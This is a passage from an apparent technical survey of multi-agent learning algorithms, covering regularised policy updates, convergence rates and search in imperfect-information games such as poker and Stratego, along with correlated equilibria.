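The bound also implies that reducing the bias tenfold makes the guaranteed convergence about 100 times slower. In the example, $L=2$, so the largest permitted step size is $\alpha/4$. Cutting the divergence to a tenth then takes at most about 10 updates at temperature 1, 920 at temperature 0.1 and 92,000 at temperature 0.01. In Sokota and colleagues' experiments, steps larger than the theorem allows often converged faster.

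### Annealing and moving the magnet

With a fixed temperature and magnet, exploitability generally levels off above zero. Sokota and his co-authors tried two ways to reach a Nash equilibrium. One is annealing, which lowers the temperature during training. In Kuhn poker, for example, they set both the temperature and the step size to $1/\sqrt t$. The other makes the magnet trail behind the policy:

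$$\rho_{t+1}(a)\propto\rho_t(a)^{0.95}\,\pi_{t+1}(a)^{0.05}.$$

The annealed and moving-magnet versions both kept reducing exploitability in four small games, and the moving-magnet version was sometimes much faster. It used the same settings in every game, while the annealing schedules varied by game.

The theory for these versions is less settled than for the fixed magnet. Kubicek and colleagues write that these regularised algorithms converge to a Nash equilibrium if the temperature falls or the magnet slowly follows the policy, at least for normal-form and sequence-form policies. But Holeček and Lisý (2026) write in *NashDreamer* that R-NaD converges to a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent converges only to a quantal response equilibrium, which leaves its exploitability above zero. The difference may come partly from how often the magnet moves. R-NaD's argument would apply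 if the players nearly solved each regularised game before the magnet moved, but in Sokota's experiments the magnet moved after every update.

### The resemblance to PPO

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is one of the most widely used algorithms in single-agent reinforcement learning. Rudolph and colleagues point out that its update has parts that serve the same purposes as the three terms of magnetic mirror descent:

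| Purpose | Magnetic mirror descent | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the expected payoff | Action values | Estimates of how much better an action did than expected |
| Keep the policy random | Penalty for distance from the magnet | Entropy bonus, usually small or absent |
| Limit the size of the update | Penalty on KL(new, old) | Clipping of the ratio of new to old probabilities, or a penalty on KL(old, new) |

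With a uniform magnet, the two terms in the second row are the same. The terms in the third row differ because KL divergence is not symmetric. If an update cuts an action's probability from 50% to 1% in a two-action game, KL(new, old) is 0.64 and KL(old, new) is 1.61. If it raises the probability from 1% to 50%, the two numbers swap. Magnetic mirror descent uses KL(new, old), so it resists bringing back an action that the policy had nearly dropped, while KL(old, new) resists dropping an action in common use. Rudolph and his co-authors think the direction is important for tabular algorithms, which need high precision, but doubt that it matters much for neural networks.

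The strength of the regularisation may matter more. For single-agent Atari games, Sokota's team kept PPO's usual entropy coefficient of 0.01. For two board games with hidden moves, they used a temperature that fell from much higher values to 0.05 after 10 million steps. Their neural version, a modified PPO with a different KL penalty and this schedule, reached much lower approximate exploitability than standard PPO. However, they tuned the temperature and step size for their own method and left PPO at its default settings, so the comparison does not show whether PPO's update or its settings caused the difference. Rudolph and colleagues propose that well-tuned PPO would also work in such games, and their benchmarks support this.

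### From whole-game policies to separate decisions

The linear rate applies to matrix games and to game trees in sequence form, which describes a policy by the probability that the player's own moves lead to each action. In Kuhn poker, a player who checks a queen half the time and then calls a bet a third of the time has an entry of 1/6 for "check, then call". Expected payoffs are linear in these entries, whereas payoffs written in terms of action probabilities contain products of probabilities from different decisions, so the proof for matrix games also applies to the sequence form. The corresponding penalty weights the entropy at each information set by the probability that the player's own moves lead there. Each update works backwards through all the player's information sets.

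Deep reinforcement learning instead updates the action probabilities separately at each information set the player visits, using Q-values, which are the expected payoffs of actions given that play has reached the decision. If this kind of update converges, it reaches an agent quantal response equilibrium, in which a player acts as if a separate agent made the decision at each information set. This generally differs from the quantal response equilibrium of the whole game. Sokota and colleagues had no proof that this version converges, but they observed convergence in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a small version of Dark Hex, in which players cannot see each other's stones. The distance to the equilibrium did not fall at every step, but over long periods it fell at a roughly linear rate.

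The obstacle is the weight CFR gives each decision. Its counterfactual values multiply the Q-value by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to the decision, and estimating them from single games requires dividing by small probabilities. External sampling avoids this division but explores much more of the game tree. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, estimate that it would visit more than $10^{200}$ information sets per iteration in Stratego, whereas one game visits at most about 4,000.

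Their algorithm, QFR, uses a third kind of value, the trajectory Q-value, which also multiplies by the probability of the player's own earlier moves. The three values differ in the Kuhn poker decision worked through for CFR, where player 1 has checked a queen and faces a bet. With uniform policies, they are:

| | Fold | Call |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | −1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual value | −1/6 | 0 |
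| Trajectory Q-value | −1/12 | 0 |

The trajectory Q-value weights each decision by the probability that ordinary play reaches it, so the program can estimate this value from play without dividing by small probabilities. But if player 1 stops checking queens, the trajectory Q-values for this decision become zero and learning there stops. QFR therefore requires every policy to explore a little, so that play can reach every information set.

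QFR also introduces a penalty that weights the entropy at each decision by the probability that both players' moves lead there, which matches the weights in the trajectory Q-values. Its other new part is a set of learning rates that increase with depth in the tree. Because the value of an early move depends on what happens later, the later policies can adapt while the earlier ones change slowly. Daskalakis et al. similarly had two players learn at different speeds, but QFR varies the speed across each player's decisions.

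Liu and colleagues prove that QFR produces at least one policy pair close to the equilibrium of the regularised game with forced exploration. The result holds whether values are exact or estimated from sampled games. They describe it as the first such guarantee for a policy gradient method in games with hidden information. The guarantee is weaker than the sequence-form theorem, which covers the last iterate. Kubicek and colleagues report that recent work has extended the convergence guarantees to policies that specify action probabilities at each information set. Neither kind of result covers neural network errors.

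### Learning from one's own payoffs

In a matrix game, magnetic mirror descent reaches its linear rate only with exact feedback. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, show that when players see only their own payoffs (bandit feedback), last-iterate convergence is fundamentally harder than average-iterate convergence. They use a family of games in which the table gives the probability that the row player loses a point to the column player:

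| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The column player's equilibrium policy is always to mix evenly, but the row player should choose the top row with probability $1/(2-6\epsilon)$. The row player therefore has to find out whether $\epsilon$ is positive or negative. If the column player mixes evenly, both rows lose half the time, whatever the value of $\epsilon$, so the row player learns nothing about $\epsilon$.

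Suppose the column player instead chooses left with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$. Reversing the sign of $\epsilon$ then changes the top row's chance of losing by $4\delta\epsilon$, and it takes on the order of $1/(\delta\epsilon)^2$ rounds to detect a difference of this size. The size of $\delta$ determines the rate:

- If the column player may stay far from equilibrium throughout, $\delta$ is a constant and the row player needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds. The error falls as $T^{-1/2}$, the usual rate for average policies.
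- If the column player's policy must converge as fast as the row player's, $\delta$ is about as small as $\epsilon$. The row player then needs about $1/\epsilon^4$ rounds, which gives a rate of $T^{-1/4}$.
- If only the expected error has to be small, the column player can stray far from equilibrium in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the rounds. The row player needs about $1/\epsilon^3$ rounds, which gives a rate of $T^{-1/3}$.

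Fiegel et al. prove that no pair of players can beat these last-iterate rates if they learn separately and cannot see each other's actions. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so the limits also apply to Markov games, where Zhang's algorithm converges at a rate of $t^{-1/4}$.

Fiegel and colleagues also give two algorithms that match the limits up to logarithmic factors. In the first, the players alternate between rounds of exploration and rounds in which they use their best current estimates, which are average policies. It achieves either last-iterate rate, depending on how often the players explore, but they must share a random number at the start so that they explore together. The second algorithm uses strong regularisation and needs no averages. It achieves the $T^{-1/4}$ rate, but the players have to choose the strength of the regularisation based on the number of rounds they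 intend to play. If they do not know that number, they have to restart the algorithm for increasingly long runs and add some extra exploration.

Seeing the opponent's actions removes the gap between the last iterate and the average. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, prove a last-iterate rate of $t^{-1/2}$ with high probability. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best known rates for matrix games of a given size are:

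| What a player sees | Last-iterate rate | Extra rounds for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average payoff of every action | $1/t$ | 10 times |
| Own payoff, error measured in expectation | $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times |
| Own payoff, error bounded with high probability | $t^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times |
| Own payoff and opponent's action | $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 times |

The table measures the distance to a Nash equilibrium. The linear rate of magnetic mirror descent is for convergence to a regularised equilibrium, so the first row does not contradict it.

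In Hait's algorithm, the players estimate the payoff table from the results of each pair of actions. They then solve the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty proportional to $\sum_a\ln(1/\pi(a))$, which grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. The players therefore keep trying every action, but try those that seem bad less often. They keep each new set of policies for twice as many rounds as the last, so they solve a new estimate only about $\log t$ times in $t$ rounds.

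Simply adding some uniform exploration to the best current policy would achieve only $t^{-1/4}$. Discarding actions that look bad also fails, because a player may need a bad action to judge a good one. Hait and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the row player tries to keep the following losses low:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| C | 0 | ε | 0 |

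If both players choose C, their NashConv is $2\epsilon$. To learn $\epsilon$, one player has to play B while the other plays C, and these action pairs have a NashConv of $1+\epsilon$. Players who rule out these pairs early can never determine how good C is.

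## Combining learning with search during play

DeepNash chooses its moves without looking ahead. Many of the strongest game programs combine learning with search, spending extra computation on the current position before each move. In chess and Go, learning and search improve each other. Hidden information undermines the usual way of combining them, and the fixes require a lot of computation when players have a lot of private information.

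### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, a program that starts from random play and knows only the rules. Its neural network receives a position and returns a probability $p(a)$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of the final result. Training repeats four steps:

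1. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network's value stands in for the rest of the game.
2. The program turns the number of times the simulations chose each move into search probabilities $\pi(a)$, and picks its move from them.
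3. At the end of the game, it records the result $z$ as 1, 0 or −1.
4. It adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss $(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln p(a)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$.

The first term of the loss trains the network's values to predict game results, the second trains its move probabilities to match those from the search, and the third penalizes large weights. The search probabilities are usually better than the network's because the search looks ahead. As the network learns to match them, later searches start from a better network.

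AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. A program with such results may still be exploitable, since trained adversaries have beaten superhuman Go programs.

Combining search with a learned value network relies on each position having a value that doesn't depend on how the players reached it. In a two-player zero-sum game without hidden information, that value is the result when both players play optimally from there. A search can therefore stop after a few moves and use the network's estimate of the value of each position it reaches.

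### Why this fails when information is hidden

In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) show the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points if either player chose scissors and 1 point otherwise. Player 1 moves first, and player 2 replies without seeing the move. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

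Suppose player 1 in rock-paper-scissors looks one move ahead, as a chess program would, and already knows the equilibrium value of every resulting position. All three values are 0, so always playing rock scores as well in the search as the equilibrium mixture. But a player who always plays rock loses a point per game to an opponent who always plays paper. The value of having played rock depends on how often player 1 plays the other moves.

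A value does exist for the whole mixture. If player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, and player 2 gives the best reply, player 1 earns

$$V(r,p,s)=\min(p-2s,\;2s-r,\;2r-2p).$$

The three terms are player 1's payoffs against rock, paper and scissors. $V$ is −1 for always playing rock and −1/3 for the uniform mixture. It reaches its maximum of 0 only at the equilibrium.

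### Treating beliefs as positions

The solution is to search over beliefs. Brown and colleagues describe a card game in which each player holds one of 52 cards. In a second version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of folding, calling or raising with each possible card, and the referee picks the action using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of both players' cards, so neither player has private information. The two versions are strategically identical if the players know each other's policies.

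A position in the second version is a public belief state, which consists of what everyone has observed and a probability for each hidden state a player might be in. This game requires 104 such probabilities. Garrido-Merchán gives an example from Kuhn poker, where the state after player 1 checks consists of the word "check" and two distributions over the three cards. Every public belief state in a two-player zero-sum game has a unique value, so a network can learn to predict it. The network must receive both players' beliefs as input, because the public history alone does not determine the value.

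A move in the second version of the card game consists of 156 probabilities, far too many for a program to search through moves as a chess program would. Programs instead run an algorithm such as CFR on the next part of the original game. CFR needs a value for every hand a player might hold, and these values change with the beliefs, so the program has to query the network in every iteration.

### Re-solving without becoming easier to exploit

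During real play, the opponent's policy is hidden, so the program cannot determine the correct beliefs. Assuming that the opponent follows the equilibrium the program has computed is unsafe. In the example above, suppose player 2 computes a policy for player 1 with a tiny error: 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. Always playing paper is a best reply to this policy, but it loses 2 points per game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

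*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) gave the first method for solving one part of an imperfect-information game, called a subgame, on its own while keeping a guarantee for the whole game. The method starts from a blueprint, a policy for the whole game computed earlier, and adds a decision for the opponent at the start of the subgame. For each possible hand, the opponent may either enter the subgame or stop and collect what a best response with that hand would earn against the blueprint. The opponent would enter with any hand that could earn more against the new policy than against the blueprint, so the program's equilibrium policy in this enlarged game, known as a gadget game, is no more exploitable than the blueprint was.

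Safe re-solving does not always improve the blueprint. Suppose player 2's blueprint in modified rock-paper-scissors is the uniform mixture. Player 1's rock, paper and scissors then earn 1/3, −1/3 and 0. Whatever player 2 does, these payoffs average zero when weighted by player 1's equilibrium probabilities, so reducing one raises another. Safe re-solving cannot raise any of them, so it returns the uniform mixture, which still loses to rock on average. Re-solving can help only where it can lower the payoffs of some of the opponent's hands without raising those of others.

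The same idea saves memory. CFR-D, an algorithm by Burch and colleagues, stores a policy only for the early part of the game, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) calls the trunk, and re-solves later parts when play reaches them. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) repeated the re-solving as a hand progressed and solved new subgames when opponents made bets missing from the blueprint. These techniques were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game with unrestricted bet sizes.

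The guarantee relies on the opponent's gain being the program's loss. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, re-solved subgames without that guarantee. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) gives a guarantee for games with more than two players, and it depends on two quantities the program can compute.

### DeepStack and ReBeL

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) replaced the blueprint with re-solving at every decision. Between moves, DeepStack keeps only the probabilities of its own possible hands and a value for each hand the opponent might hold. After its own move, it updates both from its latest solution. After a new public card, it rules out impossible hands and looks up the opponent's values for that card. The opponent's moves require no update, so DeepStack does not need to estimate the opponent's policy.

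Heads-up no-limit hold'em has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. DeepStack reduces this to at most $10^{17}$ each time it re-solves by looking only four actions ahead and using a value network to estimate the values of later play. If the network's error is below $\epsilon$ and each re-solve uses $T$ iterations of CFR, exploitability is below $k_1\epsilon+k_2/\sqrt T$, where the constants depend on the game. To play at human speed, DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes, which cuts the number of decision points to about $10^7$, but the bound is then no longer guaranteed.

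Evidence for the strength of the program that actually played therefore comes from matches. DeepStack won 0.492 big blinds per hand over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, who consider 0.05 a sizeable margin. A test called local best response, which looks for simple, profitable replies, found no weakness in DeepStack. The same test had beaten several earlier programs by more than 3 big blinds per hand, four times what a player loses by always folding. However, a stronger opponent might find weaknesses that this test misses.

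DeepStack's networks learned from about 11 million randomly generated poker situations. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go from randomly placed stones. Their program, ReBeL, generates its own training situations:

1. It solves a small subgame from the current public belief state, with the network supplying values at the edge.
2. It adds the values it computed for the starting state to the network's training data.
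3. It moves to a belief state at the edge of the subgame, chosen using the policy from a random iteration of CFR, and repeats the process until the game ends.

ReBeL uses the same random choice to make search safe during play, without a gadget game. It stops CFR at a random iteration and assumes that both players follow that iteration's policies. In modified rock-paper-scissors, the search may return a policy that always plays rock, provided it does so 40% of the time. Brown and colleagues prove that the resulting play is close to equilibrium if the network is accurate and CFR runs for long enough.

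In a shortened version of hold'em, a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, while ReBeL, which trained through self-play, became about as hard to exploit as the strategy produced by 125 iterations of CFR on that entire shortened game. In complete hold'em, ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69.

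### Student of Games

AlphaZero cannot play poker, and ReBeL's experiments covered only poker and Liar's Dice. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) presents one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. Its network takes a public belief state and returns a value for every hidden state of each player and move probabilities for the player whose turn it is.

Its search method, growing-tree CFR, starts with the current public state and its immediate successors. It then alternates between two phases:

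- In the regret phase, it runs CFR on the current tree and uses the network's values at the edge.
- In the expansion phase, it samples a hidden state from the beliefs and simulates play from there. Half the weight in choosing actions comes from AlphaZero's selection rule and half from CFR's average policy. When the simulation leaves the tree, the program adds the public state it has reached.

In chess and Go, the program adds one successor at a time because a single good move is enough. In games with hidden information, it adds all of them because the best policy may need to mix several actions.

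DeepStack could find the opponent's values in its previous search because betting in poker is public. In other games, that search may not include the current public state. When it doesn't, Student of Games starts re-solving from the nearest earlier state it did search, but expands the tree only below the current state.

Training uses what Schmid and colleagues call sound self-play. The strategies found by searches at successive moves must belong to the same equilibrium, because combining parts of two different equilibria may produce an exploitable strategy. The program ensures this by using safe re-solving in its training games. The searches provide targets for the move probabilities. The value targets come from game results and from further searches, which start at belief states that the network evaluated during earlier searches. Some belief states evaluated during these further searches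 also become starting points, so the network also learns about positions that its own games do not reach.

For a game with one initial search and $D$ re-solves, Schmid and colleagues prove that exploitability is at most

$$(5D+2)\left(F\epsilon+NU\sqrt{\frac AT}\right).$$

The first term in the large brackets comes from the network's error. $F$ is the largest number of public states at the edge of the search tree, and $\epsilon$ is the error in their values. The second term comes from stopping CFR after $T$ iterations. $N$ bounds the number of information sets inside the tree, $A$ is the largest number of actions at any of them, and $U$ is the largest difference in value between two strategies. The factor in front grows in proportion to the number of re-solves.

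More iterations shrink only the second term. They also enlarge the tree, which can raise $F$ and so increase the contribution of the network's errors to the bound. The bound is loose even for modest searches. With 10 re-solves, 1,000 information sets, four actions, $U=2$ and 10,000 iterations, the second term alone is 2,080, about a thousand times the largest possible difference in value. Schmid and colleagues could measure exploitability in Leduc poker and on a small map of the board game Scotland Yard, and in both games it fell with more training and with more search.

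In the full-sized games, they compared the program with specialised ones:

| Game | Opponent | Result for Student of Games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 with four threads and one second of search | Higher rating |
| Go | Pachi with 100,000 simulations | Rating over 1,100 Elo points higher |
| Go | AlphaZero with 8,000 simulations | Won 2 of 400 games |
| No-limit hold'em | Slumbot | Won 7 ± 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand |
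| Scotland Yard | PimBot with 10 million simulations | Won 55% of games |

AlphaZero was also stronger in chess, by a smaller margin. Schmid and colleagues suspect that Monte Carlo tree search is more efficient than CFR in games without hidden information. CFR goes through the whole tree in every iteration while the tree keeps growing, so doubling the iterations roughly quadruples the work.

In Scotland Yard, the hidden information comes from a player's own moves, whereas in poker it comes from the deal. Detectives chase a fugitive across London and see which type of transport he uses, but they see his location only in certain rounds. PimBot samples possible locations and searches from them, which does not guarantee that its play approaches an equilibrium. Student of Games beat PimBot using 400 simulations per move.

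### The cost of listing every hidden state

DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games have to consider every hidden state consistent with the public information. This is practical in Texas hold'em, where a player can hold $\binom{52}{2}=1{,}326$ different hands. In Stratego, there are over $10^{33}$ ways to arrange the pieces, and the search would need a policy for each arrangement, although the player has only one of them on the board. In a game with no public information, the subgame is the entire game.

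One way to reduce this cost is to search only positions that are possible given what the player itself knows. The Fog of War chess program Obscuro builds on this approach. An early version reliably reduced exploitability in small and medium-sized games, but it provably increases exploitability in some games.

*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that reproduces one step of a learning algorithm at the current decision instead of solving a subgame. The search samples hidden states, plays on from them to estimate the value of each action, and applies the algorithm's update to the current policy. The size of the search no longer depends on the amount of hidden information, as long as the program can draw realistic samples.

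The first test of this search was in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. With mirror descent as the update, the search scored 24.62 out of 25 in the standard two-player game and took about 2 seconds per move. The best methods based on public beliefs scored 24.61 and 24.62 but took 450 and 180 seconds per move, respectively. In a version with more hidden cards, the new search scored 24.28, while the other methods scored at most 24.18.

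### Ataraxos

The Stratego program Ataraxos uses the same kind of search. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained it by self-play with regularised policy gradients, reducing the regularisation and the size of the updates together. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses moves. They then trained a belief network on the finished program's games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. For each move, Ataraxos does the following:

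1. It samples possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from the belief network.
2. For each candidate move, it plays on from these positions with the move network on both sides, up to a depth of 40 moves, and averages the network's values for the positions it reaches.
3. It applies one update of magnetic mirror descent to its policy at the current decision and draws its move from the result.

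This update can be larger than those in training because it uses more accurate values and does not affect the policy at other positions. With 1,000 simulated continuations, a move takes about 1.3 seconds on one H100 processor.

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom another long-time competitor called the best player ever. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. DeepNash had won 19 of 28 at the 2023 event, though against different players. Sokota and colleagues put the cost of training Ataraxos at under $8,000 and estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

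Search accounts for only part of this strength, as the researchers' tests of different settings show:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Full search | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| No penalty for leaving the magnet | 2174 | 2138–2215 |
| Beliefs that assume a random opponent | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| No penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

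By the Elo formula, the 123 points gained from full search correspond to scoring about 67% against the version without search. Without the penalty in the last row, search makes the agent much weaker. The simulations use Ataraxos's own network as the opponent, so an update without the penalty exploits quirks of that network that other opponents don't share.

Sokota and colleagues applied the same techniques to three other games. In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces per side, Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three two-time world champions. Three of these series used no search because the belief network was still in training. Against Niemeijer, one of the champions, the program won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3 without search, then won 31, lost 14 and drew 5 with it. Two 50-game series are too few to establish how much search helped.

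In Hanabi, Ataraxos set new records with two, three, four and five players, and the average score rose with each additional player who used search. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which one player competes against a team of two, Ataraxos with search beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by an average of 0.199 points per deal, compared with 0.152 for the network alone.

### What is proved about searching by updates

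Sokota and colleagues' 2023 paper proves that, as the number of simulations grows, the search converges to the update it approximates, so the update's guarantees also apply to the search in the limit. In cooperative games, if the current policy gives every action some probability, a small enough mirror descent step at every decision never lowers the expected reward, and raises it whenever the step changes the policy.

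Two-player zero-sum games have no such guarantee, because a single step of magnetic mirror descent can move the policy away from equilibrium even in games where the method converged in experiments. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that imitating a single update also limits how much search can help, no matter how much computation it uses.

Kubicek and colleagues remove this limit by continuing to train the network during play. One of their methods recreates the gadget game without listing its positions. A small temporary network determines when the opponent enters the subgame and when it stops, while a belief model supplies the hidden states. The usual safety theorem applies if training reaches the gadget game's equilibrium and the stopping values are exact, but in practice both are approximate.

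Their other method keeps the magnet fixed at the blueprint. If the blueprint's NashConv is $\epsilon$, the equilibrium of the regularised game is close to it, and its own NashConv in the original game is at most

$$\epsilon+R\sqrt{\frac{4\epsilon}{\alpha}},$$

where $R$ is the largest payoff in absolute value and $\alpha$ is the temperature. The square root bounds how far the players' probabilities can move, and $R$ converts that movement into payoff. With $R=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is 0.21. The theorem thus limits the damage from further training but does not guarantee an improvement. It also assumes that the players solve the whole game again, in normal or sequence form. If they re-solve only a subgame with fixed beliefs, exploitability in the whole game can exceed the bound.

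Kubicek and colleagues tested both methods in small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc poker and Battleship. Both methods made weak blueprints less exploitable, and the gadget method generally helped more. But the gadget method slightly increased exploitability with the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc, perhaps because of noise and too little training time.

In larger games, each method played against a network that used the same extra time to continue its ordinary training. Further training during play won over 80% of Battleship games, while a single update in the style of Ataraxos gained little. The method with fixed beliefs often earned more than the gadget method, although only the gadget method has a safety theorem for subgames. These matches measure success against one type of opponent, and the games are too large to check whether the extra training also made the programs easier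 to exploit.

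## Games with more than two players or partly shared interests

Safe re-solving and most of the earlier guarantees require one player's gain to be the other's loss. With a third player, or with partly shared interests, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a fixed payoff, since two opponents' mistakes can reduce a third player's payoff. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in general. No-regret learning still offers a weaker guarantee in these games.

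### Coarse correlated equilibrium at a crossroads

No player in a coarse correlated equilibrium gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. For a joint distribution $\sigma$ over the players' actions, this means that for every player $i$ and every action $b$,

$$\sum_a\sigma(a)\,[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(a)]\le 0,$$

where $a$ is a combination of everyone's actions. Now let $\sigma(a)$ be the fraction of rounds in which the players used the combination $a$. The largest value of the left side over all $b$ is then player $i$'s average regret. If every player's average regret vanishes, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, whatever the payoffs and the number of players. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, measure the remaining distance by adding up these largest gains, counting negative ones as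 zero. In a game tree, the "actions" in this definition are whole policies.

Suppose two drivers meet at a crossroads. A driver who goes alone gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go they crash and get −10 each. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, which Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, call clearly unsatisfactory, each driver independently goes with probability 1/11. The table shows how often each outcome occurs in four coarse correlated equilibria:

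| | Both go | Only row goes | Only column goes | Both wait | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row always goes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Independent mixing | 1/121 | 10/121 | 10/121 | 100/121 | 0, 0 |
| Traffic light | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Faulty traffic light | 1/21 | 10/21 | 10/21 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The traffic light is not a Nash equilibrium, because drivers who randomize independently cannot reproduce it. Vanishing regret does not rule out poor outcomes such as the faulty light, which causes a crash in one round out of 21. A driver with a green light still has no reason to wait, because ten clear crossings make up for each crash. Both drivers average 0, the same as if they had never moved.

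The guarantee also applies only to the joint record of play. Suppose the drivers take turns, so that the record matches the traffic light and neither has any regret. Each driver's average policy is then to go half the time. If they follow these policies independently, they crash in a quarter of the rounds and average −2.25 each. In a two-player zero-sum game, a program can average each player's policies separately and deploy the result, but here the players would have to keep the correlation, for example by using a shared random number to pick a past round to replay.

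### Correlated equilibrium and swap regret

Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, is a stricter concept. Imagine that a trusted device draws a combination of actions from $\sigma$ and privately tells each player which action to take. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by disobeying after hearing the recommendation, so for every recommended action $c$ and every alternative $b$,

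$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\sigma(c,a_{-i})\,[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(c,a_{-i})]\le 0.$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to opt out before they hear their recommended action. Coarse correlated and correlated equilibria coincide when every player has two actions, as in the crossroads example, because committing to one action only changes what a player does when told to take the other.

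A coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a correlated equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who cycle through the three actions in lockstep have no regret, so their play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to play rock knows that the opponent is about to play rock too, and would do better by switching to paper.

After a small change to the game, the difference can lower the players' payoffs. Draws now give each player ½, and every action has a copy that works the same way but always earns its player ¼ less, so the original is always better. Yet if the players move in lockstep using only copies, each earns ¼ per round, while switching to any fixed action would earn a player at most 1/6. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium made up entirely of dominated actions, but no correlated equilibrium uses any of them.

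Some algorithms avoid this failure. Under regret matching, a copy's total regret falls behind the original's by ¼ per round. The original's total grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, so the copy's total eventually stays negative and the player stops using the copy. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) notes that CFR also eliminates strictly dominated actions in every finite game, and then any actions that become dominated as a result.

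To reach correlated equilibria in general, players have to minimise swap regret. This compares a player's total payoff with what the best rule for replacing actions would have earned. One such rule is "paper whenever I chose rock, scissors whenever I chose paper, rock whenever I chose scissors". If the opponent always chooses the same action as the player, and each action is played equally often, ordinary regret is 0. But this rule would have won every round, so swap regret is $T$ after $T$ rounds. If every player's average swap regret goes to zero, joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. A standard method runs a separate no-regret learner for each action, which learns what to play in place of that action, and combines the learners' outputs into one policy. Garrido-Merchán points out that researchers often say ordinary no-regret self-play reaches correlated equilibria, when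 it guarantees only coarse correlated equilibria.

### Why Nash equilibria are hard to find

Linear programming finds correlated and coarse correlated equilibria of a payoff table efficiently, because the conditions that define them are linear in $\sigma$. A Nash equilibrium must also be a product of independent policies, which makes the problem nonlinear.

Computing a Nash equilibrium is complete for a complexity class called PPAD, even with two players. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding the end of a path in a network, given a point where a path starts. The network's links are one-way, and each point has at most one link in and one link out, so the path must end somewhere. A solution therefore always exists, which is not true of NP-complete problems. A computer can quickly look up the neighbours of any point, but with $2^n$ points, following the path may take exponentially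 many steps. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing Nash equilibria would give one for every problem in PPAD. Complexity theorists widely believe that no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

Requiring payoffs to sum to zero does not make three-player games easier to solve than general two-player games. As Brown and Sandholm note, any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player who has no choices and whose payoff offsets the other two players' total.

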